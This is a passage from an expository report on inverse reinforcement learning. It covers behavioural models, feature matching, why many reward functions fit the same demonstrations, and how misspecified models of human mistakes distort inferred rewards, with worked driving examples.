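# Inferring reward functions from imperfect human demonstrations

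## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function gives each state, or each state and action, a number saying how good it is. In IRL, the behaviour is given and the reward function has to be inferred. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for solving it.

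One motive for IRL is that reward functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, distance from the curb and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could assign exact weights to these factors. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. The other motive is an interest in the preferences themselves. Economists have long tried to infer preferences from choices, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated IRL as a problem of this kind.

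### A driver choosing a route

Most IRL work describes the world as a Markov decision process. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi drivers finding their way around Pittsburgh. The *state* $s$ is the road segment the taxi is on, one of over 300,000. The *action* $a$ is the turn the driver takes at the next intersection. A *transition function* $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the Pittsburgh model, a left turn from a given segment always leads to the same street, so every probability is 0 or 1, but a model with breakdowns or sudden road closures would need probabilities in between. The driver's *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each turn on each segment.

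The reward $R(s,a)$ for a driver is mostly negative: time, fuel, stress. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later, and the *return* of a trip is the discounted total,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a trip has three segments that take 2, 1 and 4 minutes. If the reward for each segment is minus its minutes and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is $-2 - 0.9 \times 1 - 0.81 \times 4 = -6.14$. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return $J(\pi)$. A demonstration is suboptimal if the behaviour it shows has a lower expected return than an optimal policy under the demonstrator's own reward function.

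The *occupancy measure* $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action. For the three-segment trip, its entries are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and all others are zero. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward and adding up the results gives $-6.14$ again. In general, $J(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this splits the return into a part that depends only on behaviour and a part that is linear in the reward. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function.

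### Copying the driver or inferring the goal

An IRL method infers $R$ from recorded trips, given the states, the actions, and usually the transition function and discount factor. The obvious alternative is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. Cloning requires no planning and no model of the driver's goals.

A policy cloned from trips to the airport doesn't represent the reasons for its turns, so it is of little use to a driver who wants to reach the stadium. Learned penalties for left turns and local roads carry over, because a route planner can apply them to the new destination. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the reward weights do not depend on where the passenger is going, which let them learn one set from thousands of trips with different endpoints. Abbeel and Ng called the reward function "the most succinct, robust,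 and transferable definition of the task", though they presented this as a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning and did not argue for it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, states that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference. A model can easily learn the effects of one city's congestion, a platform's route suggestions or a sensor fault instead.

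A compact reward also takes less data to learn. Abbeel and Ng used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, each with its own reward, mostly zero. Their IRL method came close to the demonstrator's return after a few sample trajectories. A program that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more, because it had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, while IRL had to estimate only 64 numbers. The test also favored IRL because the demonstrator was optimal and the true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features given to the method.

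Two further reasons for inferring the reward matter more to the subject of this report. First, a learner with the right reward might outperform its teacher. If it knows that the driver was hurrying to the airport, it can leave out the driver's wrong turn. Second, the reward itself is sometimes the goal. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, note that Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values, which nobody can observe directly.

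These purposes set very different standards for the inferred reward. For *imitation*, any reward will do if planning with it yields the right behaviour, but for *preference elicitation* the reward itself has to be right. A navigation app can predict a driver's next turn without knowing whether she avoids the bridge because of the toll or because she is afraid of heights, but a city deciding whether to abolish the toll needs to know. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one measure for the gap between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, and another for the error in the reward's parameters. For pure imitation, the reward can even be dropped from the problem. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, shows the standard way to do this, which uses convex duality to turn the problem into matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure.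 A good imitation score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the demonstrator wants.

### Three behavioural models

To infer reward from behaviour, a method has to assume something about how reward produces behaviour. This assumption is called its *behavioural model*. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

All three start from the value of an action. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on:

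$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

**Optimality** is the model Ng and Russell used. The demonstrator only ever takes actions with the highest $Q^*$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

If the reward depends on the state alone, this becomes a set of linear inequalities requiring that, in every state, the observed action leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Linear programming can search for a reward that satisfies them. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, so Ng and Russell added a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy does clearly better than the alternatives. The model assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, so a driver who misses an exit must have preferred the longer road or had no preference.

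**Boltzmann rationality** allows mistakes and makes costly ones rare:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose a driver can choose between a turn that leads to a 20-minute trip and one that leads to a 22-minute trip, and ignore discounting. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the faster turn about 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, she picks it about 55% of the time, which is close to a coin flip. If the slower turn instead adds ten minutes, she takes it about once in 22,000 choices at $\beta = 1$.

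Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this formula into a statistical method. They begin with a prior distribution over reward functions, treat each observed action as evidence, and update:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\Big)\, P(R).$$

The result is a distribution over rewards, which suits a problem where several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations. They tested the method in random simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, using one demonstrator that had stopped learning before it reached the best policy and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is encouraging because neither demonstrator made mistakes in quite the way the formula assumes, but both were competent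 programs in small environments.

**Maximum causal entropy** changes what the demonstrator is trying to maximise. Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a choice is, and the demonstrator gets a bonus for it:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The best policy under this objective has the same form as the Boltzmann one, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, but $Q^{\text{soft}}$ uses a soft maximum over next actions, $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha)$, instead of a hard one. A Boltzmann driver may err at this intersection but evaluates each turn as if she will drive flawlessly afterwards, whereas a maximum-entropy driver gives extra value to roads that leave many tolerable ways to continue. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who knows she may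 slip up and could sensibly prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several tight connections.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their 2008 model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model divides probability at each turn, so it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Its probabilities for the same routes change when the trip runs from B to A.

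Their 2008 version makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its return, which is sound when actions have deterministic outcomes but not when chance is involved. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the formula can then make a risky shortcut look likely merely because it would have a high return if it succeeded, as though the driver could choose the outcome. Ziebart's 2010 "causal" version fixes this by letting each action depend only on what the demonstrator has seen so far.

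Nobody in this literature thinks that people behave in any of these ways. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

### The fitting loop

In maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state and action: $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The taxi example used 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn.

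1. Propose weights $\theta$.
2. Solve the planning problem for those weights, which gives the policy that the behavioural model predicts.
3. Add up the discounted features under that policy, and do the same for the recorded behaviour.
4. Move the weights by a small step in the direction of the difference (demonstrated total minus predicted total), and go back to step 2.

If real drivers travel more miles on the interstate than the predicted ones, the interstate's weight goes up. The updates stop when the totals agree. Gleave and Toyer show that this procedure also finds the weights under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. This view allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum, but the original justification then no longer applies. Step 2 takes the most computation because every pass solves a planning problem from scratch. It also requires knowledge of how the world responds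 to actions.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route. The learned preferences therefore predicted routes only modestly better than the assumption that drivers want to save time. The researchers had also discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, so the data left out some of the messiest driving. The score measures only how well the model imitates the drivers' routes, and nobody asked the drivers whether the learned weights matched their preferences.

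### What matching the features guarantees

Abbeel and Ng proved the result that explains why the loop compares feature totals at all. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy, and suppose the demonstrator's true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi$ for some unknown weights $w^*$ of length at most 1. The return of any policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

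$$\big| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \big| \;\le\; \lVert w^* \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns to achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's reward function, without having to identify that function. It repeatedly searches for the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When no weights leave a margin above $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states.

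But the inequality holds in both directions, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's totals can be at most $\varepsilon$ worse or better than the demonstrator. It therefore loses as much reward to mistakes as the demonstrator does, to within $\varepsilon$.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour but did not always learn a plausible reward. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and each time the algorithm produced candidate policies from which a person picked the best by inspection. The chosen policies all had recognisably the same style as the demonstrations. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, collisions made up about 12% of the demonstrator's discounted total and 13% of the learner's. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The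 learner did the same and crashed about as often, but it gave collisions a slightly positive weight, which meant that its reward function treated them as desirable. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, add that the guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. With the same reward but different transition probabilities, the matched policy can do arbitrarily badly. They suggest that noisy behavioural models could make it possible to outperform the demonstrator. A method that attributes part of the behaviour to random error can fit a reward on that basis, then plan for that reward without the error. The new policy no longer matches the demonstrator's totals, so Abbeel and Ng's proof no longer applies to it. Whether it serves the demonstrator better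 depends on whether the behaviour it leaves out was a mistake.

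## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose a driver acts exactly as the behavioural model assumes, and a researcher knows her policy perfectly, how her actions affect what happens on the road, and how heavily she discounts the future. He still can't work out her reward function, and watching her for longer won't help because he already knows her policy.

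In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain this by counting. On a map with 300,000 road segments and three possible turns on each, a reward function $R(s,a)$ consists of 900,000 numbers. The driver's policy gives only two independent numbers per segment, because the probabilities of the three turns must add up to 1. That leaves 300,000 numbers undetermined, one for each segment.

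For a maximum-entropy driver, they also work out what the free numbers are. Pick any function $v(s)$ at all as the value of being in each state. Exactly one reward function then yields both that value function and the driver's policy:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $R = \alpha \log \pi$. Under this reward, the driver likes the turns she usually takes, and she has no destination and no need to look ahead. A reward function with a large reward at the airport could produce exactly the same driving. Cao and colleagues explain that an action's value combines its immediate reward with preferences over future states, and that the policy gives no way to separate the two.

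### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Some of this ambiguity does no harm, at least while the environment stays the same. The simplest case is **positive scaling**. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. An optimal driver behaves the same at any scale, but a Boltzmann driver makes fewer mistakes when every reward is doubled, so her behaviour determines the scale if the researcher knows her $\beta$. If he doesn't, the data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale.

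**Potential shaping** is less obvious. Let the reward depend on the next state as well, and choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any trajectory, the driver gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again on departure. After discounting, these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state:

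$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Within each state, every $Q^*(s,a)$ also shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change either. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case where $\Phi$ equals $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

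The earlier trip had rewards of −2, −1 and −4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a return of −6.14. If the second segment has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0, the first reward becomes $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$, the second becomes $-1 - 10 = -11$, and the third stays at −4. The first segment now looks very good and the second very bad, but the return is still $7 - 0.9 \times 11 - 0.81 \times 4 = -6.14$.

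When actions have uncertain outcomes, **next-state redistribution** can change the reward for each outcome while preserving the expected reward of every state and action. Any such change leaves the ranking of policies the same. Suppose a drawbridge is up half the time. One reward function gives −5 for choosing the bridge, whether it is up or down. Another gives 0 if the bridge is down and −10 if it is up. The expected reward for choosing the bridge is −5 under both, so they rank all policies identically.

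In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider environments where the transition function and discount factor are fixed and every state is reachable. They state that two reward functions then rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. They add that, with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ fixed, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies the same. So if the demonstrator follows one of these two models, every reward function that fits her policy ranks policies as her own does.

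The numerical distance between two reward functions does not reliably show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

### What happens when the environment changes

Of the three changes, only scaling is safe everywhere. Return to the trip with the shaped rewards, and suppose the driver could also have taken a direct road from the same starting point, at a cost of 3 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original and shaped rewards both favour the direct road, by −3 to −6.14. Now use the two reward functions to plan for someone more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original rewards, the long trip returns $-2 - 0.5 - 1 = -3.5$, so the direct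 road is still better. Under the shaped rewards, the long trip returns $7 - 5.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and wins. The bonus for reaching the second segment is still 9, but the later penalty of 10 now counts for only 5. In general, planning with a new discount factor $\gamma'$ leaves behind a spurious reward of

$$(\gamma - \gamma') \sum_{t \ge 1} (\gamma')^{t-1}\, \Phi(s_t),$$

which, for a lower discount factor, pays the planner to visit states with high potential.

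A change in the dynamics can cause a similar problem. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition function, because the bonus and the penalty both depend on where the driver goes. But many IRL methods learn a reward $R(s,a)$ that does not depend on the next state. The bonus of 9 then becomes part of the reward for driving the first segment. If roadworks divert traffic from the first segment straight to the third, the driver receives the bonus but not the penalty. The diverted trip returns $7 - 0.9 \times 4 = 3.4$ under the learned reward but −5.6 under the original rewards, so a planner using the learned reward would wrongly prefer it to the direct road.

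Redistributing reward between an action and its outcome can preserve behaviour in one environment but change it in another. Suppose a driver always takes a detour with a penalty of 3 to avoid a drawbridge with an expected penalty of 5. Her behaviour fits two reward functions equally well. One gives a penalty of 5 for choosing the bridge, and the other gives a penalty of 10 only if the bridge is raised, which happens half the time. If the city changes the schedule so that the bridge is raised only a tenth of the time, the detour is still better under the first function. Under the second, the expected penalty for the bridge falls to 1, so the driver should switch.

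### The feasible reward set

An optimal demonstrator reveals even less than a noisy one. A Boltzmann driver's choice frequencies show how much better one turn is than another, while an optimal driver shows only which turn is best. The rewards that remain possible form the *feasible reward set*. Write $\eta_E$ for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Since a policy's return is $\eta^\pi \cdot R$, her behaviour is optimal exactly when

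$$\eta_E \cdot R \;\ge\; \eta^\pi \cdot R \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Each rival policy contributes one linear inequality. There are infinitely many policies, but Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use linear-programming duality to replace these inequalities with a finite list. A reward $R$ is feasible if and only if some function $v$ satisfies

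$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad \sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) = \eta_E \cdot R,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The inequalities make $v$ a ceiling on what anyone could earn from each state, and the equation requires the demonstrator to reach that ceiling from the start. Kim and colleagues extend the set to imperfect demonstrators by letting them fall short of the ceiling by a stated amount.

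If a reward is feasible, so is any positive multiple of it, and the sum of two feasible rewards is also feasible. The feasible rewards therefore form an unbounded cone. This cone always contains the constant reward, which gives every policy the same return and so makes every behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues remove the scaling ambiguity by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, but a constant reward can still meet these requirements, and they warn that a solver may return it, depending on how it breaks ties.

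Amin and Singh argue that no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward, because someone who is indifferent to everything might do anything, including what the researcher saw. They therefore require an algorithm to infer rewards correctly only for demonstrators who are not indifferent. This seems reasonable, but it means the algorithm may attribute preferences to someone who has none.

### Places the demonstrator never goes

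Suppose a demonstrator at a fork always takes the path to something worth 3 and never enters a side room that is equally close. Let $x$ be the value of what is in the room. If both places are $k$ steps away, optimality requires $3\gamma^k \ge x\gamma^k$, so $x \le 3$. The demonstrations place no other constraint on $x$. She would walk past the room whether $x$ were 2.99, 0 or −1,000,000, so more demonstrations of the same choice would not help distinguish these values.

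The value of $x$ doesn't matter for a program that only has to copy her walk. But suppose someone blocks the path, and standing still is worth 0. Entering the room is the best plan if $x$ is 2.99 and the worst if $x$ is −1,000,000. Two IRL methods could fit the demonstrations perfectly but infer values of $x$ that lead to different plans.

Amin and Singh give a similar example, in which an agent on a grid takes the shortest route to cell X from wherever it starts. The obvious explanation is that only X is rewarding, but another cell, Y, might carry a smaller reward, just enough for the agent to pass through it when a shortest route to X goes that way.

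The size of this ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. A Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting would enter a room worth 2 about 27% of the time, so the researcher could estimate its value from how often she visits. If she passed the fork 1,000 times without going in, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that the room is worth less than about −2.8. Under the optimality model, the same 1,000 walks fit a room worth 2.99 just as well as one worth −2.8. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that she makes mistakes at a known rate. If she actually always takes the better option, the Boltzmann analysis will wrongly assign a negative value to a pleasant room.

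A May 2026 theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* characterises exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour when a maximum-entropy demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps in one environment. Two reward functions $R(s,a)$ lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, with potentials that may vary over time, plus changes to state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. Scaling the reward adds no further ambiguity because the entropy weight $\alpha$ is fixed. The theorem extends earlier results of this kind from finite tables of states and actions to continuous quantities such as position and speed.

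The main step of the proof is short. Add a term $h_t(s,a)$ to the reward, and let $\psi_t(s)$ be the resulting change in the optimal value of each state at time $t$. If the policy stays the same, the log-probability of each action does too, which forces

$$h_t(s,a) = \psi_t(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

wherever the demonstrator goes. This is potential shaping with $-\psi$ as the potential. Elsewhere the equation places no restriction on $h$, so the reward there could be anything.

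A maximum-entropy demonstrator tries every available action with some probability, so the unvisited places in the theorem are those that no policy could reach from the starting states. These include a locked side room but not an unlocked one, which the demonstrator would sometimes enter. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting what value a learned reward will assign to a locked room after somebody unlocks it.

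### Watching the same demonstrator in several environments

Observing the agent in a second environment can help to narrow down the reward functions that fit its behaviour in the first. In Amin and Singh's grid, moving the walls reveals that Y is rewarding too. With a third arrangement of walls, the agent prefers Y when X is at least 11 steps away and Y is at most 4, which limits what their relative values could be.

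Amin and Singh then ask how much an experimenter could learn about the rewards by controlling all the transition probabilities and seeing what an optimal agent would do in every state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Each choice shows which state has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds by binary search until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's position on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 27 experiments: ten for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

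Nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic. They also tested a version in which the experimenter can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the best single maze they tried, the estimated reward for the worst-estimated cell was off by more than 5. They therefore choose each new maze so that the agent's response will rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they report that this identifies the reward effectively.

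Cao and colleagues show that two environments are often enough for maximum-entropy demonstrators. Suppose two drivers share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or face different dynamics. The formula at the start of this section gives the reward in terms of either driver's policy and value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \Big[\gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - v(s)\Big] - \Big[\tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s') - \tilde v(s)\Big].$$

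The researcher observes the left side, and the unknowns are the two value functions, $v$ and $\tilde v$. The map with 300,000 segments gives 900,000 equations for 600,000 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. For example, the impatient driver takes the direct road, but the shaped reward predicts that she would take the long trip. Her choice therefore rules out a reward function that fitted the patient driver perfectly.

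The equations may still not determine the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if some pair of non-trivial potentials fits both environments. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the same condition and study whether the demonstrations allow generalisation. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

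Observing a demonstrator who faces a deadline can sometimes replace observing her in a second environment. If the reward stays the same over time, a demonstrator with ten steps left has the same preferences as one with two steps left but faces a different problem. Cao and colleagues prove that these differences can also determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the demonstrator can reach every state before the deadline and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

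All of these results assume that the reward function stays the same across settings. This is easy to stipulate for a simulated agent. With human demonstrators, a researcher who wants to use two discount factors has to find two people with identical preferences but different levels of patience, or one person whose patience changes while nothing else does.

In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, a person and a machine act together, and the person can actively work to resolve the machine's uncertainty. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity remains if the person and machine interact in only one environment.

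The same difficulty arises when the demonstrator is responding to somebody else. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, such as rangers choosing patrols and poachers choosing where to hunt. If the rangers never change their patrol strategy, the poachers' choices reveal only how attractive each option is on average under that strategy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in some games, no number of such observations guarantees that the leader can find a nearly optimal strategy. Their algorithm deliberately varies the leader's strategy, and the loss from planning with the learned reward after $K$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

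### Choosing one reward from the set

Often the demonstrator can be observed in only one environment, but the program has to act in a new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the methods for this into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any feasible reward, in the hope that it is close to the true one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. "On-average" methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the feasible rewards.

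In the side-room example, the choice of method can change what the program does. Suppose again that the path has closed and that standing still is worth 0. With a best-case method, the program may enter or stay out, depending on which reward the method happened to pick. A worst-case method needs a lower limit on $x$, because otherwise the possible loss from entering is infinite. With a limit of −1,000, entering could lose 1,000 and staying out could lose at most 3, so the program stays out. Averaging also needs a limit. If every value from −10 to 3 is equally likely, the room is worth −3.5 on average and the program should stay out. If the range is −2 to 3, the average is 0.5 and it should enter. The decision then depends on the range the researcher chose, not on the demonstrations.

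Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem in a common way of averaging rewards, which treats all those between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others, so the method favours certain behaviours even before there are any demonstrations. They propose a different bounded set that gives each relevant policy equal weight in the original environment. The average reward over the feasible part of this set, its *centroid*, has a simple formula. If the demonstrator is optimal, the rescaled centroid gives each action in a visited state a reward of 1 if she took it and 0 if she didn't. In states that never appear in the data, their algorithm gives every action $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions, so an unvisited room counts as mildly good even if it holds a catastrophe.

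For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Apart from its scale, this is the reward of the driver who has no destination and likes her usual turns. If the behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment yields a policy that is optimal under the demonstrator's true reward. This may not hold in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids in a 10-by-10 grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from the one in the demonstrations. Under the resulting policies, the agent mostly tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated cells. That would suit a demonstrator who cared about the actions themselves, but not one who was using them to reach a destination.

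## What is inferred when people's mistakes are modelled wrongly?

So far the researcher has known exactly how the driver's reward function produces her behaviour. With real people he has to guess, and if he guesses wrong, he may infer a reward function that ranks their options in the wrong order, no matter how much data he collects.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a driver chooses between the same two turns every morning. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in value between turns $a$ and $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies:

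$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

If she takes the better turn 70% of the time, the formula gives it an advantage of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Her mistakes on the other mornings do no harm, because the model assigns them some probability and, over many mornings, still rates the better turn higher.

Now suppose she takes the worse turn 70% of the time, because she learned the route before the city retimed its traffic lights. The formula gives the worse turn an advantage of 0.85. Under the Boltzmann model, a person can make mistakes but is never more likely to make a particular mistake than the right choice, so the researcher concludes that the driver prefers the turn she takes most often. More data only makes him more confident in this wrong conclusion. After 100 mornings, his 95% confidence interval for the worse turn's advantage runs from about 0.42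 to 1.27, and after 10,000 it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

Mistakes that are random, but not in the way the model assumes, cause a milder problem. Suppose a distracted driver picks between two turns at random one morning in five and chooses the better one otherwise. She takes the better turn 90% of the time whether it saves ten seconds or ten minutes, so the formula gives that turn an advantage of 2.2 in both cases. This identifies the better turn but doesn't reflect how much time it saves, which matters when a planner has to trade this turn off against something else.

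Inference can also go systematically wrong when people forget things or when the researcher misunderstands their situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, from which an IRL algorithm might infer that she intends to reset passwords. If the researcher wrongly assumes that a person could have taken an action, the algorithm may infer that she strongly values not taking it.

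The damage from such errors is hard to measure, because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated biased people by altering one part at a time of the equation that defines the value of an action. The simulated demonstrators overestimated their control over chance events, expected good luck, weighed losses too heavily or looked only a few steps ahead. Exact Bayesian inference that treated a systematically biased demonstrator as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. Some of their environments had 64 candidate reward functions, so an even prior would give the true one a probability of 1/64, and a method that does worse than that has lowered the true one's probability.

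Chan and colleagues found that many biased demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones did, provided the algorithm had the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver behaved the same way whether or not she liked speed, while a short-sighted driver began to pass on the right only if she liked speed. An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging, but the biases and environments were simple, and each simulated person had only one bias.

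### A task finished on the last day

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which the wrong model of a person leads to a confident but wrong estimate of her reward, and then to no estimate at all. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she does the work by the ninth day, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth, while an IRL algorithm estimates $R$ from her choices.

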